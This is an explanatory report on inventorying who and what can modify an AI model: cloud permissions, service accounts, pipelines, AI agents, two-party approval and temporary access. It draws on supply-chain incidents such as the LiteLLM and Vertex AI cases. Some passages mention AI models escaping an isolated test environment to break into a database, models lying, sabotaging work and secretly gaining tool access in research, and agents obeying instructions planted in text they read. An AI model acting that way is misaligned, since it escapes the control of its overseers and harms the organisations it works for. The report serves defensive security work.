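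But the analyser covers much less than the whole graph. At its launch, the internal analysis handled one kind of file storage and two kinds of database. A checkpoint store on AWS could well qualify, but a code repository or a job scheduler wouldn't. If the invented developer kept its checkpoints in such a store on AWS, the analyser should find the training job's role, but not the 40 people whose code the job runs. Its findings also list users and roles rather than people, so if 26 engineers share a role, the company has to look up who they are.

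Whoever compiles the list will probably also need to add by hand the people who could grant themselves access. AWS describes an evaluation of the policies in force, which may miss an administrator who has no access now but could write a policy granting it. AWS provides a separate analyser for external users, including contractors and outside evaluators who log in from their own AWS accounts.

Two practical details could mislead a company that relied on the tool. AWS charges for each resource it monitors, which gives customers a reason to select only a few. RAND notes that researchers may copy weights to another server to work on them, and such a copy has its own permissions and would go unexamined if nobody selected it. The analyser also needs permission to look. If it doesn't have it, it raises an error, as AWS explains in *IAM Access Analyzer error findings*, and a team that reads only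 the ordinary findings could take silence about a store as good news. (There is an upper limit too: the internal analysis doesn't work for organisations with more than 70,000 users and roles. A developer with 300 staff is unlikely to reach it.)

### Who the people are

Checking the list against each group in the company is useful, because the search probably missed any group with nobody on the list.

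Researchers and training engineers need write access most, since their job is to change models. They can typically edit training code, start runs and save checkpoints. This group also includes interns. The dispute at ByteDance began with an intern who could interfere with colleagues' training runs.

Data staff choose sources, run filters and prepare example conversations. Evaluation staff can change the tests and the scoring code, and release managers can mark a file as approved.

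Cloud and cluster administrators rarely have reason to alter a model, but they can reach almost everything. One remedy is to give them access only when they need it. Anthropic's page of safety policy updates (2026) includes a non-binding plan from October 2024 to replace persistent, high-privilege access to model weights with temporary access. Staff would have to give a justification and get an employee's approval. Under this system, an export of the settings page might list almost no one, so the inventory should also record who can request access and who can approve it.

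Security staff often run the account system, so they can add themselves to any group. They may also manage software that installs programs on every employee's laptop, which would let them act through an engineer's machine while the engineer is logged in. Someone outside the security team should check this part of the list, because it is awkward for the team to report on its own access.

Executives can belong on the list for two reasons. A founder may still have an administrator account from the company's first months, which will show up in an export of accounts. An executive may also have the authority to overrule an approval, which the export may not show. If the software accepts the executive's decision in place of the usual approval, the executive should be listed like anyone else who can change the model. A spoken order to an administrator is different because the administrator can refuse,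 though refusing a chief executive is probably hard. The company should write down who has this authority even if no system records it.

Contractors may do any of these jobs, and many of the people who rate a model's answers are contractors. The main difficulty is that their records may be with an agency instead of in the staff directory, in which case the company gets no notice to close their accounts when their contracts end.

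Staff at a data centre or cloud provider can reach the machines physically or through the provider's systems. A technician who removes an encrypted disk could destroy a checkpoint but would struggle to change it in a specific way. Someone who controls the machine while it runs the model could do more, because the weights are normally unencrypted in its memory. The developer can't count these people, who won't appear in its exports and aren't included in the 75. It can only list the provider as a single entry, noting what the provider has promised by contract.

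Outside evaluators test a model on behalf of the developer or the public. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, sort the access evaluators might need into six types, from sending the model queries to reaching its internals, its training data and the computers it runs on. They drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, and their seven categories of risk include "Model Manipulation" and "Access Persistence". An evaluator who only sends queries doesn't change the model unless the developer later trains on those queries. One who runs code on the developer's machines may have write access, perhaps because lending them a researcher's role was quicker than creating a narrower one. Hurel and colleagues include time-bound access among the principles behind their recommended controls, and this is easy to apply to an evaluator's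 account because the work usually has an end date.

### How many people is too many

The best-known limits on how many people can access a model's weights come from RAND's report on stolen weights. It sets out five levels of security, the third of which is meant to protect against insiders and organised criminals. At that level, at most 100 people may run their own code on the weights through a system that limits how much data comes out. At most 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 may copy them.

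The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about how many people should have access to a model's weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless a company cuts that number aggressively, for example to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified. RAND suggests that better interfaces can ease the conflict, because researchers who can work without being able to copy the weights are less of a danger.

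That is good advice for preventing theft, but it could mislead a company worried about modification, which RAND's report does not cover. One of RAND's examples is a server that accepts code and data from approved researchers and returns at most 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, copying out a one-terabyte model would take about 285 years, but uploading code that alters the weights could take seconds unless the server also blocks changes to the weights. Another interface RAND describes is meant to let trusted researchers fine-tune a model, and so change it, without being able to extract it. A company could therefore meet all three of RAND's limits and still have a hundred people who can modify its model.

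Anthropic has also classified insider risks as "basic" or "sophisticated" according to the insider's access to model weights, not their skill. The LessWrong post *anthropic is probably not meeting its rsp security* quotes the definitions from an earlier version of the company's safety policy. A basic risk came from someone with neither persistent nor time-limited access to systems that process the weights. A sophisticated risk came from someone who had persistent access or could request time-limited access.

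Counting people who can request access was sensible, and the inventory should include them for the same reason. The rest of the definition doesn't suit an inventory of who can modify a model, because a person who could rewrite the system prompt or add documents to the training data, but had no access to systems that process the weights, would have counted as only a basic risk. In May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the scope of the security standard it was then applying to its more dangerous models, so the standard required no protection against the people who could most easily alter the weights.

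Anthropic's more recent position is broader but less binding. The February 2026 rewrite of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) moved away from fixed lists of controls for future models, which the company had found too rigid, and instead set out what a developer should be able to argue convincingly. Version 3.4, which took effect in July, recommends that developers whose AI could automate AI research show that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access couldn't use it to do catastrophic harm. The argument has to cover unauthorised modification of models, and would probably require controls on employees and contractors "up to and including the company's CEO". Anthropic recommends this for the whole industry and says it can't commit to following it alone.

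## Listing the automated systems that can make a change

Programs make most of the changes to a model. People write the training code and choose the data, but a training job saves the checkpoints, and other programs compress the finished weights, copy them to the serving machines and update the registry. Each of these programs belongs on the list because it needs write access, and many run at night with nobody watching. Listing a program can also lead to adding people, as the training job led to adding Dev.

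### How programs get access

A program usually acts through a service account, an identity made for software instead of a person. To use the account, the program presents a credential such as a token or key, which is a long string of characters. Anyone else with that string gets the same access. Some tokens work until somebody cancels them, while others expire so soon that a thief would have to use them almost at once.

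Cloud platforms also let users attach a service account to a job. The platform supplies the credentials while the job runs, so nobody has to copy a key into a file. But the job then gets the permissions of whichever account the user chose.

Two more invented employees show why this matters:

```
Farid -- can edit -->  release pipeline --> checkpoint store
Grace -- can attach the training job's account to -->  her own job --> checkpoint store
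```

A pipeline is a series of steps that software carries out automatically, such as testing new code and then releasing it. Farid is in much the same position as Dev, except that he edits the pipeline's configuration file, where he can add an instruction that overwrites a checkpoint. Grace can't edit the pipeline or the training code, but she can start her own job under the training job's service account. The store will accept whatever that job writes, because it checks the account and not the code. So anyone who can edit a program, attach its account to a new job or read its key effectively has all of that program's permissions.

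People who can only start a program have less power, since they can't rewrite its instructions. They often supply an input, however, such as the name of the checkpoint to convert. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) warns that attackers have inserted commands into pipelines through inputs as ordinary as the title of a proposed code change. (PyPI is the public site from which programmers install packages for the Python language.)

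People without personal keys may still be able to make changes through an automated system, which companies can easily miss. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* describes how Mozilla.ai publishes its any-llm software. No maintainer holds a PyPI token, and only an automated workflow can publish a release. The article concludes that nobody could use a compromised developer account to publish a malicious package, but this is true only if the account can't change the workflow, or the code it publishes, without someone else's agreement. The set-up is still a good one because there are no personal tokens to steal, but an inventory that recorded "no maintainer can publish" would be wrong.

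### A training job with more access than its creator

In November 2024, researchers at Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, disclosed two vulnerabilities in Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for training and serving models (The Hacker News, 2024). One is a clear example of Grace's kind of access.

A Vertex AI customer can train a model by submitting a custom job, which is code that runs on Google's machines. According to Unit 42's *ModeLeak*, the job ran with the permissions of a Google-managed service account instead of those of the person who submitted it. That account could create, delete, read and write every storage bucket (roughly, a top-level cloud folder) in the customer's project. A user with only the permission to create custom jobs could therefore run code with all of that access.

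If a developer had kept its checkpoints in such a project, anyone who could create a custom job could have overwritten them. The bucket's settings page would have shown Google's service account instead of these people's names, and an auditor could easily have dismissed that account as part of the platform.

The other vulnerability let a malicious model, once deployed, copy the customer's other models. It gave read-only access, so it matters more for theft than for modification. Google fixed both vulnerabilities, but customers still have to replace the default account themselves. Google Cloud's documentation for the platform, now called the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, says that a custom training job runs under a Google-managed account unless the customer attaches another one. For example, the customer can create an account that can access only one bucket and attach it to a particular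 job.

According to Google's reference pages for one type of computing resource, users need the "actAs" permission on a service account before their programs can run under it. An administrator can therefore list everyone who has "actAs" on an account that can write to the checkpoint store. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform access control with IAM* also lists separate permissions for creating training jobs, creating tuning jobs, editing schedules, uploading models and deploying them, and the administrator should search for each. Many people will have these permissions through a ready-made role. For example, the platform's general editor role includes the right to create custom jobs. Google Cloud warns that ready-made roles often contain more permissions than people need.

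An account with narrow permissions gives no protection until jobs run under it. If an engineer forgets to name it when submitting a job, the job runs under the default account. Batch inference, in which a model processes a large set of inputs at once, uses Google's account for storage even when the customer has attached another. An engineer can check which account each type of job runs under by submitting a harmless job of that type that prints the account's name.

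The same problem later appeared with AI agents. In a 2026 investigation, Unit 42 deployed an agent on Vertex AI and found that its service account had excessive permissions by default. Google responded by explaining more clearly how it uses accounts and recommending that customers supply their own, according to The Hacker News (2026). That helps customers who read the documentation, but most companies probably keep the default until somebody has a reason to check it.

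### Finding the programs

A company can find automated systems with write access in two ways. It can export a list of every identity with write permission at each write point and filter out those that belong to people, which also finds programs that haven't run for months. Or it can look up which account made each recent change, which finds programs whose access came through a route that the export missed. The table lists more specific places to look.

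| Kind of program | Where to look | Who can edit or trigger it | Why companies miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any service account | Permissions at each write point | Anyone who can attach it to a job or create a key for it | It isn't in the staff directory and never resigns |
| Scripts that use an access token | Each platform's list of tokens; code and settings files that contain one | Anyone who can read the token | The platform lists the token under the person who created it |
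| Build and release pipelines | Configuration files in every repository, and the credentials each pipeline can read | Anyone who can change those files | They look like code, not like an account with access |
| Scheduled retraining | The scheduler's recurring jobs | Anyone who can edit the schedule or the data it will use | Nobody starts it, and the person who set it up may have left |
| Format-conversion bots | The account that saved each converted or compressed file | Anyone who can submit a file | People assume that only the format changes |
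| Job scheduler | The accounts under which it can start jobs | Its administrators, and anyone who can submit a job | It counts as infrastructure |
| Training on users' ratings | The source of the reward model's training data | Every user, slightly | The votes arrive as data |
| AI agents | Apps that staff have connected to the code host; agents' own accounts | Anyone who can instruct the agent or write text that it reads | An agent may act under an employee's name |

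Scheduled retraining needs particular care because someone can misuse it without doing anything unusual. If a job retrains a classifier every Sunday on whatever is in a certain folder, an employee can change the classifier by adding files to that folder on Saturday, without starting a run. The job runs because the company once approved the schedule, even though nobody has approved that week's data.

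For each program, the company should record an owner, a purpose, its effective permissions, the age of its key, when it last used the key, and who can edit or trigger it. The owner should be a current employee who can say whether the program still needs its access, rather than a team, since teams merge and disband. Recording the purpose helps reveal excess permissions. For instance, a program that measures the quality of checkpoints has to read them but rarely needs to overwrite them.

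The date of last use shows which accounts the company might be able to close, although a program that runs once a year will look abandoned for eleven months. The age of a key sets an upper limit on how long a thief could have had a copy. An attack in 2026, for example, depended on old credentials that nobody had replaced.

### How a security scanner exposed LiteLLM's release keys

LiteLLM is open-source software that many companies use to connect their programs to language models. In March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of it on PyPI. They didn't need to alter LiteLLM's main code because they had obtained its release credentials through Trivy, a program that scans software for security flaws.

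The attackers, TeamPCP, had started with Trivy's own pipeline. Pluto Security's *Analyzing the Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM* says that in late February they exploited a mistake in its configuration and extracted a powerful access token. Trivy's team disclosed the incident on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but not all of them, so the attackers kept some access. On 19 March they used a service account called aqua-bot to publish a poisoned version of Trivy, according to Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*. They also redirected all but one of the version labels on the component that runs Trivy inside other projects' pipelines. Akamai reports that they used a token they had stolen three weeks earlier.

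LiteLLM's pipeline ran the scanner. In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer explain that every step of the pipeline shared one environment, which held permanent keys for publishing releases (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026). The pipeline also didn't specify a fixed version of Trivy. When the poisoned version ran, it could read the release keys, although a scanner has no reason to publish anything.

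PyPI says people downloaded the malicious versions of LiteLLM more than 119,000 times. The malware ran on installation and sent passwords, keys and files to the attackers. PyPI says 2 hours 32 minutes passed between upload and quarantine, whereas Dholakia and Jaff say the packages were live for about 40 minutes. PyPI's figure looks right, because 119,000 downloads in 40 minutes would be nearly 3,000 a minute, and LiteLLM normally gets about 1,700 installations a minute.

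The attack changed AI software but, as far as these accounts show, did not change any model. It still matters for a developer's inventory, because malware of this kind could collect the keys of any training job that installed the package. An inventory could also leave out the program that mattered, since someone asked to name everything that could publish LiteLLM would have named the release step but probably not the security scanner. The company should therefore list, for each credential, every program that could read it, whatever the program is for.

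A list like that is also useful after a theft, because a team that doesn't know which keys a pipeline could read can't be sure it has replaced them all. Trivy's team didn't replace all of its keys.

LiteLLM has since begun to run its tests, security scans and releases in separate, isolated environments and to use tokens that expire quickly. It also deleted roughly 6,000 old branches (parallel copies of the code) to give attackers fewer ways in. An auditor who reads only the main branch may miss an older, still-working copy of a pipeline on another branch.

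In an earlier attack on another Python project, Ultralytics, the attackers also exploited the project's workflows and then its publishing token, as PyPI explained.

### Older cases: tokens, a bot and open registries

Some of the best evidence about models themselves comes from 2023 and 2024, and parts of it are out of date. For *+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed*, Lanyado (2023) searched public code on GitHub and Hugging Face in November for strings in the format of Hugging Face tokens. He tested each one by asking Hugging Face whom it belonged to and what it allowed, and found 1,681 that worked. Tokens belonging to 655 users had write permission, and 77 of those users had tokens that could write to organisations' accounts.

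Those organisations included Meta, EleutherAI and BigScience, which published the well-known open models Llama 2, Pythia and Bloom. Lanyado created an empty model page under Meta's name to confirm his write access. He could also write to 14 datasets, some with hundreds of thousands of downloads a month. He reported no sign that anyone had used the tokens to tamper with a model, but anyone who found them before he did could have done so.

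Many of the organisations, including Meta and Google, cancelled their tokens on the day he told them. TechTarget's *Exposed Hugging Face API tokens jeopardized GenAI models* reports that Hugging Face later said it offered companies more precise permissions for tokens and was working with GitHub to keep valid ones out of public code. The count of 1,681 is therefore a poor guide to how many tokens are exposed today. A company can still use the same method by searching its own code for tokens and checking with each platform what those tokens allow.

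The organisation should also test old tokens. Hugging Face had announced that it was retiring one type of token, and its own software refused to accept them. Lanyado changed a few lines of that software and found that he could still use the tokens to download private models from the site. Hugging Face then fixed this.

A weakness in Hugging Face's conversion bot shows how much people trust a program's name. Many models used a file format that can run hidden code when opened. Hugging Face created a safer format, Safetensors, and a bot that converted models to it and proposed the new file to each model's owner. *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face*, published by the security company HiddenLayer in February 2024, found that the bot opened the unsafe files in the same environment that held its token. Anyone could therefore run code there by submitting a file.

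An attacker could have taken the token and used it to propose changes in the bot's name to any public model, or altered models as the bot converted them. HiddenLayer stopped before taking the token and reported no sign that anyone else had taken it. By then the bot had made 42,657 contributions, and Google and Microsoft had accepted some of them. The bot's change was the only one accepted for one Google model.

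The owners still had to accept each change, but they would have seen an official account offering a security improvement, in a file that nobody can read by eye. HiddenLayer warned Hugging Face before publishing so that Hugging Face could close or protect the service. A company with its own conversion bot can check the bot's output instead of trusting it. Changing the format alone doesn't round the weights, so a second program can check that the numbers are identical before and after, provided that it opens the original in an isolated environment.

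Some container registries let people make changes without an account. These registries store packaged programs, sometimes with a model inside, and are separate from the model registry that records approvals. In *Silent Sabotage*, a survey for the security company Trend Micro, Oliveira and Fiser found 8,817 container registries that were meant to be private but let anyone in without a password. They judged that 6,259 of these would also accept uploads.

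Oliveira and Fiser inferred their estimate of about 70% from the servers' responses, without uploading anything. Another researcher managed to place harmless files in 3,719 of 4,569 open registries, so the estimate seems reasonable. Oliveira and Fiser found 1,453 different AI models in the registries they examined more closely, but they don't say how many were in registries that accepted uploads.

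Trend Micro said in 2025 that the number of exposed registries had doubled since 2023. A company that finds one of its own registries exposed should list "anyone on the internet" in the inventory until it has closed off public access, because an export of accounts won't show the exposure.

### Users' ratings

Users who vote on a model's answers have a small amount of write access, because a program collects their votes and adds them to the training data. That program needs a service account and an owner, like any other.

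Votes aren't spread evenly across subjects, so a small group of users could cast most of the votes on a subject that gets few. In an invented example, an assistant receives a million votes a week, of which 400 concern answers about one small company. If someone controls 100 user accounts and each casts one vote a day on that subject, they add 700 votes a week. That is less than 0.1% of all votes but 64% of those on the subject. The campaign might still fail to change the model's answers, depending on how much weight training gives to the votes. A developer that checked only the overall total would be unlikely to notice the extra votes.

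The inventory can't name every user who submits ratings, so it should record which models learn from ratings, who can submit them, how often the program imports them and whether anyone reviews them first. It should also name the employees who set how much weight ratings get in training, since they have much more influence than any user.

### AI agents that write code and run experiments

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it edit files, run commands or start training jobs. AI developers now rely heavily on agents to build new models. Anthropic said in June 2026 that its model Claude writes over 80% of the company's internal code, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. OpenAI said the share of its computing power devoted to writing internal AI code had grown a hundredfold in six months.

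Neither figure shows how much write access the agents have. If an agent can draft a change to the training code but can't merge it, the person who accepts the draft has the write access. If the agent can merge the change itself or submit a training job, it has write access, as an engineer would. A company could have agents write nearly all of its code under either arrangement. But when agents write that much, reviewers have far more to read, and some will probably approve changes they haven't understood.

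The inventory has to treat an agent differently from a program that does the same thing every time, such as a conversion script. Nobody can predict an agent's actions by reading its code, because it chooses its own steps and may use any permission it has, including one nobody expected it to need. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models taking a cybersecurity test had escaped from an isolated environment and broken into a database at Hugging Face. The inventory should therefore record everything an agent could reach, not just the task it was given.

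Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, argue that organisations should treat AI agents with authorised access as insiders. Their memo concerns the United States government, whose rules on insider risk mostly refer to "a person" or "personnel" and so may not cover AI systems. They point out that the usual definition of insider risk requires only authorised access and a harmful action, which can be a mistake.

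Their argument is convincing for the inventory. A company that builds its list from the staff directory has the same gap as those rules. But they also call the risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people, which seems too strong. Much of their evidence comes from research settings, where models have lied, sabotaged work and secretly gained access to restricted tools, and they acknowledge that models may not behave this way in ordinary use.

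Agents also differ from employees in ways that affect the list. A company can start hundreds of copies of an agent in an afternoon, and they may all share one account. An agent may also follow instructions in the text it reads. If it reads bug reports from the public and can merge code, a stranger who writes a bug report might be able to influence the training code. The list of people who can trigger an agent should therefore include everyone who can write to anything it reads, even if the most precise entry possible is "members of the public".

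### An agent's own account or its user's

A company can run an agent under the account of the employee who started it or give the agent its own account. Using the employee's account is simpler. The agent can never do more than that employee can, so nobody can use it to gain a colleague's permissions. The company also doesn't have to assign an owner to a new account, and the agent's access ends when the employee leaves.

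But the agent also gets all of the employee's permissions. If an engineer who can overwrite checkpoints asks the agent to draw a chart, the agent can overwrite checkpoints too. The log records both the engineer's actions and the agent's under the engineer's name, so an investigator can't easily tell them apart. The company also can't disable the agent's account without locking out the engineer.

An agent with its own account can have much narrower permissions, and the company can switch it off without affecting other accounts. But everyone who can instruct the agent gains its permissions. If it can start training runs and all 300 employees can message it, then all 300 can start training runs. This is the same problem as with the Vertex AI jobs, except that the user doesn't have to write any code.

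Giving an agent its own account can also weaken two-party approval. If an engineer asks the agent to change the training code and then approves the result, one account wrote the change and another approved it, but only one person was involved. If the agent had used the engineer's account, software that stops people from approving their own changes would have blocked the approval.

On balance, a separate account is better for any agent that can reach a write point, if the system records who started each task and refuses anything that person couldn't do alone. Approval software should also count the agent and that person as one person. For an agent that only drafts text or reads documents, the employee's account is probably good enough if the company can remove its write permissions.

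Companies may have to let some agents share accounts. Google Cloud allows at most 20 custom service accounts per project, region and service, so a company with hundreds of agents couldn't give each agent its own account within one project. It could instead create an account for each kind of task and give every run a number that appears in the log.

### Thirty-one service accounts instead of nine

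The invented developer's official list has nine service accounts that can write to the checkpoint store. A search from both directions finds 31. Eight of the 31 have no owner, either because the owner left or because nobody recorded one.

| Service accounts with write access (invented developer) | On the official list | Found | Without an owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job scheduler, training and scheduled retraining | 3 | 6 | 1 |
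| Build and release pipelines | 4 | 8 | 1 |
| Conversion and copying | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Evaluation | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Reward model updates from users' ratings | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| AI agents | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Old experiments and unknown purposes | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| **Total** | **9** | **31** | **8** |

The developer then asks who can edit or trigger these programs. It already counted the administrators and the 40 people who can merge training code without review in the earlier search. Apart from them, 17 people can edit or trigger at least one of the programs. Six of the 17 were already among the 75 for another reason, such as belonging to a group with access to the store. The other 11 bring the number of people who can change the model through its checkpoint store to 86.

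The 11 might include a product manager who can start the release pipeline and choose which checkpoint it uses, or a support engineer who gives instructions to one of the agents. The total excludes users who vote on answers. The developer still has to search for programs at the other six write points.

The eight accounts without owners are the most urgent. Deleting them immediately would be risky because one may belong to a job that users depend on. The developer can instead remove an account's write permission on a weekday morning, record what it removed and see whether anything fails. Whoever reports a failure is a good candidate to own the account.

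## Setting roles and approvals, and checking the settings

At the invented developer, 86 people and 31 service accounts can change the model through the checkpoint store. Most of them don't need to. The developer can grant fewer permissions and require a second person's approval before the remaining ones have any effect.

### Designing roles

Under role-based access control, people get permissions only through their roles. When an engineer moves from evaluation to research, an administrator replaces the engineer's old role with the new one and doesn't have to search each system for old permissions.

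Companies usually design roles around two principles. Least privilege means that an identity gets only the permissions its work requires. Separation of duties means that no identity can carry out every step of a harmful act alone. A company can follow one principle and still break the other. For example, if an engineer's job is to train, test and release a model, she can have all three permissions under least privilege, but separation of duties requires the company to split the job. A start-up with five engineers may not be able to do that, and will have to rely more on approvals.

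Broad roles spread because they save time. An engineer who needs one permission asks for the role a colleague has and gets thirty other permissions too. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes one remedy, an internal service called AccessManager. When a user searched for a resource, GPT-4 suggested specific roles that would give access to it, so that people relied less on "broad, generic, and over-permissive roles". A person still checked the suggestion. A company without such a tool could get much of the benefit from a search page that lists the narrowest role first.

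Changing the tools people use can narrow a role further. Anthropic's *Previous goals* includes several candidate security projects that the company listed in February 2026. One was a pilot in which all interaction with its models, including research and training, would go through APIs instead of raw weights. A researcher could then use an API to fine-tune a copy of a model, but couldn't overwrite the original unless the API offered that option. Anthropic started two other projects instead.

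### Approving access and approving changes

Two-party approval can mean that a second person approves someone's access, or that a second person approves what they do with it. The difference matters a lot when the access lets them modify a model.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a two-party control on access to model weights. An employee who needs access authenticates with a physical security key, gives a reason and gets a second person's authorisation at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. The control is meant to prevent theft, and it makes theft harder because an attacker who takes over one account can't reach the weights without a second person. It protects less well against tampering, because the second person approves only the reason for access, not the changes made afterwards. An engineer with a good reason to open a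 checkpoint store might overwrite a file there.

A person who approves a change sees the edit itself. OpenAI's 2024 design required several people's approval both to access storage containing model weights and to merge code into the branch from which OpenAI deployed its research infrastructure. OpenAI also restricted who could create or start the pipelines for that infrastructure. At the invented developer, such a restriction would have blocked Farid's route.

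OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a later document that explains how the company meets Californian and European rules, still lists multi-party approval for unreleased weights and detailed logging. It adds regular reviews of who can reach model parameters through an interface. In August 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced that the company had changed its research systems to reduce standing privileges, permissions that an account holds all the time. The expiring grants of 2024 evidently hadn't eliminated these privileges, though many of the remaining ones may have belonged to programs.

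Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) proposes two-party control for every system involved in developing, training, hosting and deploying advanced models, which would include training data and system prompts. It also proposes that nobody have permanent access to critical production systems. The control Anthropic later described was narrower. By 2025 it had applied two-party control to weights and tightened its code review, with extra reviewers for some changes, a cryptographic signature on every commit (a saved change to the code) and a named team responsible for each critical part. Neither measure clearly covers system prompts.

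Both forms of approval rely on the two accounts belonging to different people. Banerjee and Aarne open their report with an imagined attack in which Chinese operatives take over the accounts of several engineers at one developer. An attacker who controls two accounts can make a request from one and approve it from the other. Requiring the approver as well as the requester to touch a physical key makes this much harder.

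Two dishonest colleagues could still cooperate, with one approving the other's request. The American standards agency NIST suggests rotating approvers, and software can go further by choosing the approver at random. If one of ten possible approvers is dishonest, a random choice will pick that person one time in ten. The requester could cancel and resubmit until the software picks their accomplice, so the software should assign a resubmitted request to the same approver.

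### Making the software refuse

A written approval rule, like the one that somebody circumvented at xAI, needs software to enforce it.

Code hosts already let an administrator lock the main branch, so that a change goes in only after someone other than its author approves it. There are some well-known ways around the lock. An author can get a harmless change approved and then add another line, so the host should cancel the approval whenever the code changes. Some hosts exempt administrators by default. Anyone who can edit the lock's settings can switch it off briefly, so changes to those settings need a second approver too.

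Cancelling approvals creates more review work. Anthropic uses Claude to help with routine changes, especially to less sensitive files, and with minor updates to changes already approved. Anthropic has also instructed its coding agent to run a security review before it proposes a change. This check is useful, but an AI review shouldn't count as the second approval, because an agent reviewing its own code is still the author, and a second copy of the same model may miss the same flaw.

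It is better to approve the code and data that go into a training job than to have a second person approve every job. Researchers may start hundreds of experiments a day, and their colleagues would soon approve them without looking. The scheduler accepts only code from the locked branch and data from an approved version of the dataset, and rejects any setting typed in by hand that would replace either. The job can save new checkpoints but can't overwrite old ones.

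A researcher can then start a run alone, but the resulting model reaches no users until two people promote it. The company's rules should state that such a run counts as authorised. Otherwise every ordinary experiment would count as unauthorised retraining, and the term would not help anyone find the runs that matter. The tests before promotion are still needed because a researcher could produce a bad model from approved inputs, for example by leaving out the examples that teach it to refuse.

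In the registry, the release manager requests promotion and a second person approves it. The approver needs to see the file's hash, the test results for that exact file, and the prompt and settings used in the tests. An approver who sees only a model's name and a green tick is trusting whoever produced the tick.

Google's Binary Authorization for Borg, an internal check on software and configuration, is a good example to follow for controlling changes to serving (Google, 2019). A change must be reviewed and approved before it enters Google's central code repository. Google's systems then build the program verifiably from that code. At deployment, the check prevents unauthorised jobs from starting, and it keeps an audit trail of the code and configuration in the jobs it covers. *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024, states that the check applies to all services on Borg,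 the system that runs Google's jobs across its machines, and gives insider risk as the reason for it.

Checking at deployment catches changes that bypassed the repository. If xAI's servers had refused any prompt that didn't match a reviewed version, an employee who skipped the review could not have changed the live prompt. Google's descriptions concern code and configuration, though, and weights are harder to check this way because they have no readable source. The nearest equivalent is for the server to load only files that the registry lists as approved. Signatures and records are then needed to confirm that a file came from the training run listed as its source.

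### Access that expires

Some work needs direct access, such as repairing a damaged checkpoint. The company can grant it for a few hours at a time. Suppose the 12 people on the invented developer's official list have permanent access to the checkpoint store, for a combined 2,016 hours a week. If each of them instead gets two four-hour grants a week, the total falls to 96 hours, or about 5% as much. An attacker who steals one of their passwords on a random night probably won't be able to get in. Because the grants expire, nobody has to remember to remove people who change jobs, such as the Beijing engineer whose old account still worked.

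The main drawback is that access requests interrupt people's work. Someone who has to ask twice a week will ask for longer grants, and a colleague who has approved the same request many times will stop reading it. If most grants last a month, staff in effect have permanent access again, with extra paperwork. The company can watch for this by recording how long each grant lasts and for how much of that time the person used the access.

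A person with four hours of access can create a key, schedule a job for next Sunday or add an account to a group, and all of these keep working after the access expires. This matters especially when the access allows changes to a model, so temporary roles shouldn't include permission to create credentials, schedule jobs or give other people access.

### Emergency access

Approvals fail when the approver is asleep or the approval system is down. In its catalogue of security controls, NIST tells organisations to consider this risk where dual authorisation (approval by two people) could delay an urgent response to protect public safety. A reasonable example is a chatbot that starts giving users dangerous medical advice overnight.

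Most companies therefore keep an account or procedure that bypasses the usual approvals. Without one, engineers under pressure will invent their own, perhaps a shared password that nobody later changes. But an account that bypasses approvals is an attractive target for attackers, and an insider could treat any small outage as an excuse to use it.

The company can limit the danger by making the use of emergency access easy to notice. Holders use a separate account that isn't needed for ordinary work, with a physical key that they keep locked away. Using the account alerts the security team and at least one person outside the holder's own department, through a system that the account can't switch off. The access ends after a few hours, and the next working day someone else examines every change and approves or reverses it.

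A narrower permission would cover many emergencies, because most urgent repairs restore an earlier version that worked, as when OpenAI rolled back the sycophantic GPT-4o update. An on-call engineer could have permission to restore any version that two people had previously approved, but not to deploy a new one. She could misuse this permission only by bringing back an old model with a known flaw, which is a much smaller threat than an untested model. The company would still need full emergency access in case the registry or approval system failed, but far fewer people would need to hold it.

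### The SL5 draft

The most demanding published design is meant for attackers that most companies couldn't hope to stop. SL5, the highest security level in RAND's 2024 report, is meant to withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) turns part of that level into requirements. It is a preliminary draft (version 0.1, March), built on NIST's catalogue, and covers only measures that take years to prepare. It aims to enable developers to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The acknowledgements include security chiefs from OpenAI and Anthropic, with a warning that this doesn't imply endorsement.

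The design puts weights in "Weight Enclaves", isolated sections of a network that already has no outside connections. An enclave contains only the systems that need direct access to protected weights, such as those for training, fine-tuning and serving. Its machines run only code that the company has tested and cryptographically signed. Researchers commonly write and run code interactively, but nobody may do so inside an enclave.

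The rule about signed code is the most valuable part of the draft for controlling modification. Dev's merged code would need testing and a signature before it ran near a checkpoint, and Grace's own job would never start. A developer with 300 staff can't afford the radio-shielded rooms that the draft also requires, but it could apply the signed-code rule to its training machines.

Two people must authorise each sensitive command. If the command operates on weights, at least one of them must belong to the highest of five vetting tiers. A company can enforce this with an approval system, or by splitting a cryptographic secret so that neither person's part works alone. Splitting the secret is stronger, because no administrator can make the software skip an approval.

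Employees' obligations increase with each tier. At the third, they report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. At the fourth, they also give notice of travel, and both they and their referees go through interviews. At the fifth, restrictions continue after they leave the company. The company repeats its checks every 18 months for the lowest tier and every 13 months for the highest. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that private vetting is inherently limited and that companies may need government help. Partly for this reason, they want two people involved in each sensitive operation.

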